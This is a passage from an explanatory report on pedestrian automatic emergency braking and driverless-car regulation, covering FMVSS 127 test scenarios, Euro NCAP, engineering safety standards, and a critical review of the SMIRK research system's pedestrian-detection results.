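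*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists the pedestrian scenarios. An adult or child dummy crosses from the left or right, stands in the car's path or walks along it. In one scenario, parked vehicles hide the dummy at first. Some tests take place in the dark, with at most 0.2 lux of light on the track, about as much as a full moon gives. Testers run these with low beams and again with high beams.

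Two more tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, which can reflect radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more of braking. In the mildest events in NHTSA's Tesla investigation, cars lost 10 mph over three seconds. That is about 0.15 g, so an AEB system that braked that gently would pass. The two tests also can't show how often a car brakes for a shadow or a picture of a person.

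The standard bars carmakers from fitting a switch just to turn off automatic emergency braking, with exceptions for police vehicles and for uses such as towing. This stops drivers from disabling the system even if their car keeps braking for no reason, so the weakness of the false-alarm tests matters more.

These requirements apply only in the test conditions: a dry road, clean sensors, no rain, fog or smoke, and no driving towards a low sun. A car that can't detect anyone in glare could therefore comply. However, the car must warn the driver when a blocked sensor degrades its performance.

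Carmakers originally had until 1 September 2029 to meet the standard. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review it. The litigation and a regulatory freeze left manufacturers unsure whether the standard would take effect, and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The agency is still seeking comments on the proposal, although its headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is final.

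NHTSA's reason for the delay is that 2025 models have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. That is plausible. AB Dynamics' *What does the upcoming FMVSS 127 AEB protocol mean for automotive testing?*, from another test-equipment company, says that some current cars come close to the standard and that the night-time pedestrian tests are harder to pass. But NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, including people in rear-end crashes. On that estimate, a two-year delay could lead to about 700 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their cars before they have to. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a campaign group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the government is also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on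 automatic braking too.

### What can a test with a dummy show?

Europe has both a legal minimum and a more demanding voluntary test. Since July 2026, EU law has required automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on all new cars, but the required track test takes place in daylight. Euro NCAP, which runs the voluntary test, also tests at night. It uses adult and child dummies that cross from either side, emerge from behind parked cars, walk along the road, or stand or walk in the path of a turning or reversing car. In most of the crossing tests, the car travels at 10 to 60 km/h. Euro NCAP gives partial credit for slowing before an impact, and its 2026 protocols add more variations on the standard scenarios.

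A dummy test checks everything from the sensors to the brakes, and it puts every car through the same event without endangering anyone. If a car hits the dummy in conditions its maker says it can handle, something is wrong with the car. A pass is weaker evidence because, by the rule of three, a car that avoids the dummy in 20 runs could still hit it up to about 15% of the time.

A pass is also weak evidence that the car will detect people who don't resemble the dummy, or even the same dummy in other clothes, as the Honda in IIHS's trials showed. The standard dummies aren't in wheelchairs, lying in the road or dressed in reflective workwear. Manufacturers can buy the same dummies and train on images of them, so a car may do better on the track than it would with a person of the same size.

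Testers could make a pass more informative by changing the dummy's clothing, height and posture without announcing the choices in advance. A rating programme could do this more easily than NHTSA, because US law requires safety standards to be objective, and a manufacturer must be able to tell whether its car complies.

### Rules for driverless cars

| Rules | Who decides before release | Requirement on recognising people | Status |
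|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer, which certifies its own cars | None for the automated driving system | Behaviour tests planned |
| California permits | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | General: the maker certifies that the car can respond to road situations lawfully | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Must detect and respond to road users, including pedestrians; no miss rate | In force since 2022, at first for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year |
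| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads | A national approval authority | Must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h | In force since 2021 |
| UN rules for automated driving in general | Depends on the country | General duty to detect and respond to road users | Draft in January 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, which authorises each type of vehicle | None specific; must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Passed; full operation planned for late 2027 |

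Under self-certification, a US manufacturer can sell a car that meets existing safety standards without federal approval, though NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. The agency has been considering stronger oversight since at least 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of automated driving. According to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), the agency now plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, and hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. It is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a brake pedal.

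California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. In 2025 it proposed requiring a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars.

The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles, about half the US rate for human drivers. No developer could demonstrate this by test driving before release, since it would take 600 million miles without a death, by the rule of three. Approval therefore depends on an audit of the developer's safety work, along with track and road tests.

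The draft UN rules also rely on a safety case and an audit. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in January 2026. Even if the UN adopts the rules, they won't bind US manufacturers unless NHTSA turns them into a US standard.

Britain's comparison with a careful and competent driver is stricter than Waymo's comparison with an average one, and it covers more than reaction time. A British regulator reviewing the Santa Monica case would have to consider whether a careful driver would have passed the school at 17 mph.

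### What do the engineering standards add?

The sensors and software in Uber's car in Tempe worked as Uber had designed them to, but the design was inadequate. The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, so it does little to prevent this kind of failure.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, but not deliberate attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The developer lists what could go wrong and looks for the conditions that would trigger it, then tests the known dangerous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is too high, the developer changes the system and repeats the process.

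ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers how developers specify and check their data, train and test a model, and monitor it after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to the whole driverless vehicle. It calls for an independently assessed safety case, and for measurements after release that would show whether the case's assumptions were wrong.

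The reflective strips that kept several cars from detecting people in the dark show how these standards work together. Under ISO 21448, the developer would treat the strips as a triggering condition and work out how often the car will meet people wearing them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would check that the training and test data include enough of these people. Under UL 4600, they would have to support the claim that the car detects road workers, then keep checking it once the car is on the road. None of the three standards sets an acceptable miss rate, so the developer has to choose one and justify it.

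### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases in full. Borg and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies, built a pedestrian automatic emergency braking system called SMIRK so they could publish everything, including the code and images. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of documentation. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

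SMIRK's radar looks for anything the car would reach within four seconds. A camera detector then decides whether the object is a pedestrian, and another check rejects objects that look unfamiliar. If the object passes both, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

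The SMIRK team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They judged a miss to be more severe but easier for the driver to correct, because she can still brake. She can do almost nothing about a sudden needless stop. This is why SMIRK doesn't brake for unfamiliar objects. The same reasoning wouldn't hold for a driverless car, which should slow down for an unfamiliar object in the road.

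Under the data requirements, images must be relevant to the domain, complete (for example, with pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres), balanced by sex and age, and accurately labelled, with boxes no more than 10% too large. The team recorded 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures. They also recorded 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

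They trained the detector on three of the figures, all adults, and kept three others for the final test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the detector ran that test. The table shows the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
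| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first three rows are calculated over all images, a few per cent of which contain no pedestrian, so the detector found a larger share of the people than the figure in the first row. SMIRK also had to locate people to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second, and it did both easily.

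The last row shows that SMIRK missed one of its requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met them all. The requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. The complete system failed 2.3% of runs, which is under the limit the team used but over the one the requirement sets.

### The check that rejected a construction worker

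The detector alone raised too many false alarms. The team set its confidence threshold to give one false alarm per 1,000 images on the development data, but it gave two to four per 1,000 on new figures and shapes. To get below the limit, the team also needed the check for unfamiliar objects.

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild the kinds of images it trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the original is unlike those images. SMIRK rejects any object for which this difference exceeds a set limit. It then keeps rejecting that object, so one wrong rejection can make it miss the same object many times in a row. The team switched the check off for objects within 10 metres of the car, where it was unreliable.

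The check rejected all of the shapes, but misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. According to the published counts for each figure, about 92% of the extra misses were of the construction worker. He did not appear in the training images, and the check evidently treated him as something other than a person.

A calculation from the same counts shows that SMIRK missed the man in about 9% of the images in which he was within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, which the system met overall only because it did much better on the woman and the child. SMIRK must also recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but it has no numerical limit for each figure.

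The whole-system tests didn't reveal this weakness. The team tested 25 of 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction, chosen to cover every pair of values. SMIRK started braking in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. Even half a second of hard braking would have slowed the car by about 3.5 m/s, so either the brakes acted very late or something else went wrong. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the car barely slowed.

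SMIRK never braked for a shape in 13 planned scenarios or in 13 more with slightly altered values. But 26 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of needless braking as high as 11%.

### What limits SMIRK as an example?

The final test used more than 200,000 images, but they show only three simulated people. Thousands of images of one figure are weak evidence of how well the detector recognizes anyone else. The background hardly varies either, so the detector had few chances to mistake a post or a poster for a person. All the shapes also had the same simplified radar echo.

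SMIRK's results for children suggest that its task was easy. It found the child in 99.4% of images where the child was within 80 metres, although its training images contained no children. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on real streets missed 44% of children on average. SMIRK's training images lacked children despite a data requirement for balance by age, because the team checked the balance only across the whole collection.

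SMIRK is still a useful example because it is open enough for outsiders to find these problems. Later work fills some of the gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a specification for data and training that didn't exist when the SMIRK team started. In 2023 Waymo described how it builds a safety case for a driverless service, but did not publish the full evidence. Developers could also replace SMIRK's equal weighting of missed images with newer scores, such as those based on braking effort.

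### From a defined domain to the next software update

A developer should first state the conditions the car will operate in, using terms that someone else can check, such as a top speed and a minimum level of light. The car must also recognise when it is leaving those conditions. The conditions can limit the weather and the roads, since a taxi service can choose not to run in heavy snow. But they shouldn't limit which people the detector has to recognise, because no company can keep wheelchair users or people who have fallen over off the street.

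The developer must next test the detector on each group of people in each condition. The limits should apply to every combination, since SMIRK's overall average did not reveal its failure on the construction worker. By the rule of three, showing that a detector completely misses fewer than 1% of people takes about 300 encounters without a miss. Testing ten groups in five conditions would therefore take about 15,000 encounters, all with different people. That is a lot of labelling, but far less work than the driving needed to measure deaths.

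Whole-car tests can then check that the car brakes in time for the people it detects. Track tests with dummies cover the most dangerous situations, and simulation covers many more variations. Neither replaces the detector tests, as SMIRK's 25 scenarios show.

The developer can then release the car in stages, first with a safety driver, then without one on a few streets at low speed. Before each stage, they should write down which results would allow the next stage and which would return the car to an earlier one. California's proposed 50,000 miles would be a weak test if developers counted only injuries. Driving that far without injuring a pedestrian shows only that the rate is below one per 17,000 miles, while human drivers injure one per 2.9 million on Waymo's benchmark. Late detections are common enough to be a better measure at this stage.

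The developer has to keep monitoring the detector after release. NHTSA's March 2026 *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* proposes to keep requiring incident reports for driverless cars and Level 2 driver assistance, with some changes. These reports don't include people whom the car failed to detect but didn't hit, so the developer also needs regular samples of independently labelled recordings.

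Every software update needs new tests, but engineers can reuse the recordings by running the old and new versions on the same encounters. Suppose the old version misses 100 people in 100,000 encounters and the new one misses 110. If the two versions had been tested on different encounters, a difference of 10 could easily be chance. But suppose they were tested on the same encounters, and both missed the same 95 people, while the old one missed 5 others and the new one 15. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the update made the detector worse, and the engineers can review the recordings of those 15 people to find out why.

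Developers should add some new recordings each time they retest the detector, because a team that keeps testing on the same people will gradually tune the software to them. An update that changes how the car drives also needs new simulations or track tests.

### Is this too weak, or too costly?

The company making a safety case chooses the limits, collects the evidence and writes the argument, so critics can fairly object that it is marking its own work. SMIRK's team formally inspected its requirements and used separate engineers for the final test, but the test reported in its paper still used a limit three times too lax for one requirement. An outside assessor with access to the data could catch such errors, but a company under commercial pressure has reasons to choose a lenient assessor.

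Regulators may not have the staff to check detectors themselves. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, and that 19 rules ordered by Congress were still pending in December 2024. If companies had to publish their miss rates by group and condition, researchers and insurers could do some of the checking.

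The opposite objection is that all this costs too much and delays cars that could save lives. For automatic emergency braking, NHTSA put the cost of its standard at $354 million a year, or a little over $20 for each new vehicle. It assumed that most cars would need only new software and that 5% would need an extra radar. In 2026 the agency said the technology had progressed less than expected, which suggests that those assumptions were optimistic. But NHTSA put the benefits at more than 17 times the cost, so by its figures the standard would be worth having even if it cost five times as much.

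The developer of a driverless car must show more. The SMIRK project took two years to cover one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather, and driving in a city requires far more evidence. A small company may struggle to pay for it. If its cars are safer than human drivers, each year of testing also leaves people exposed to worse drivers. The cost and delay are good reasons to keep the first stage small and cheap, since a few slow cars with safety drivers can do only limited harm. They don't justify skipping the detector tests, which the company can run on recordings while those first cars collect more.
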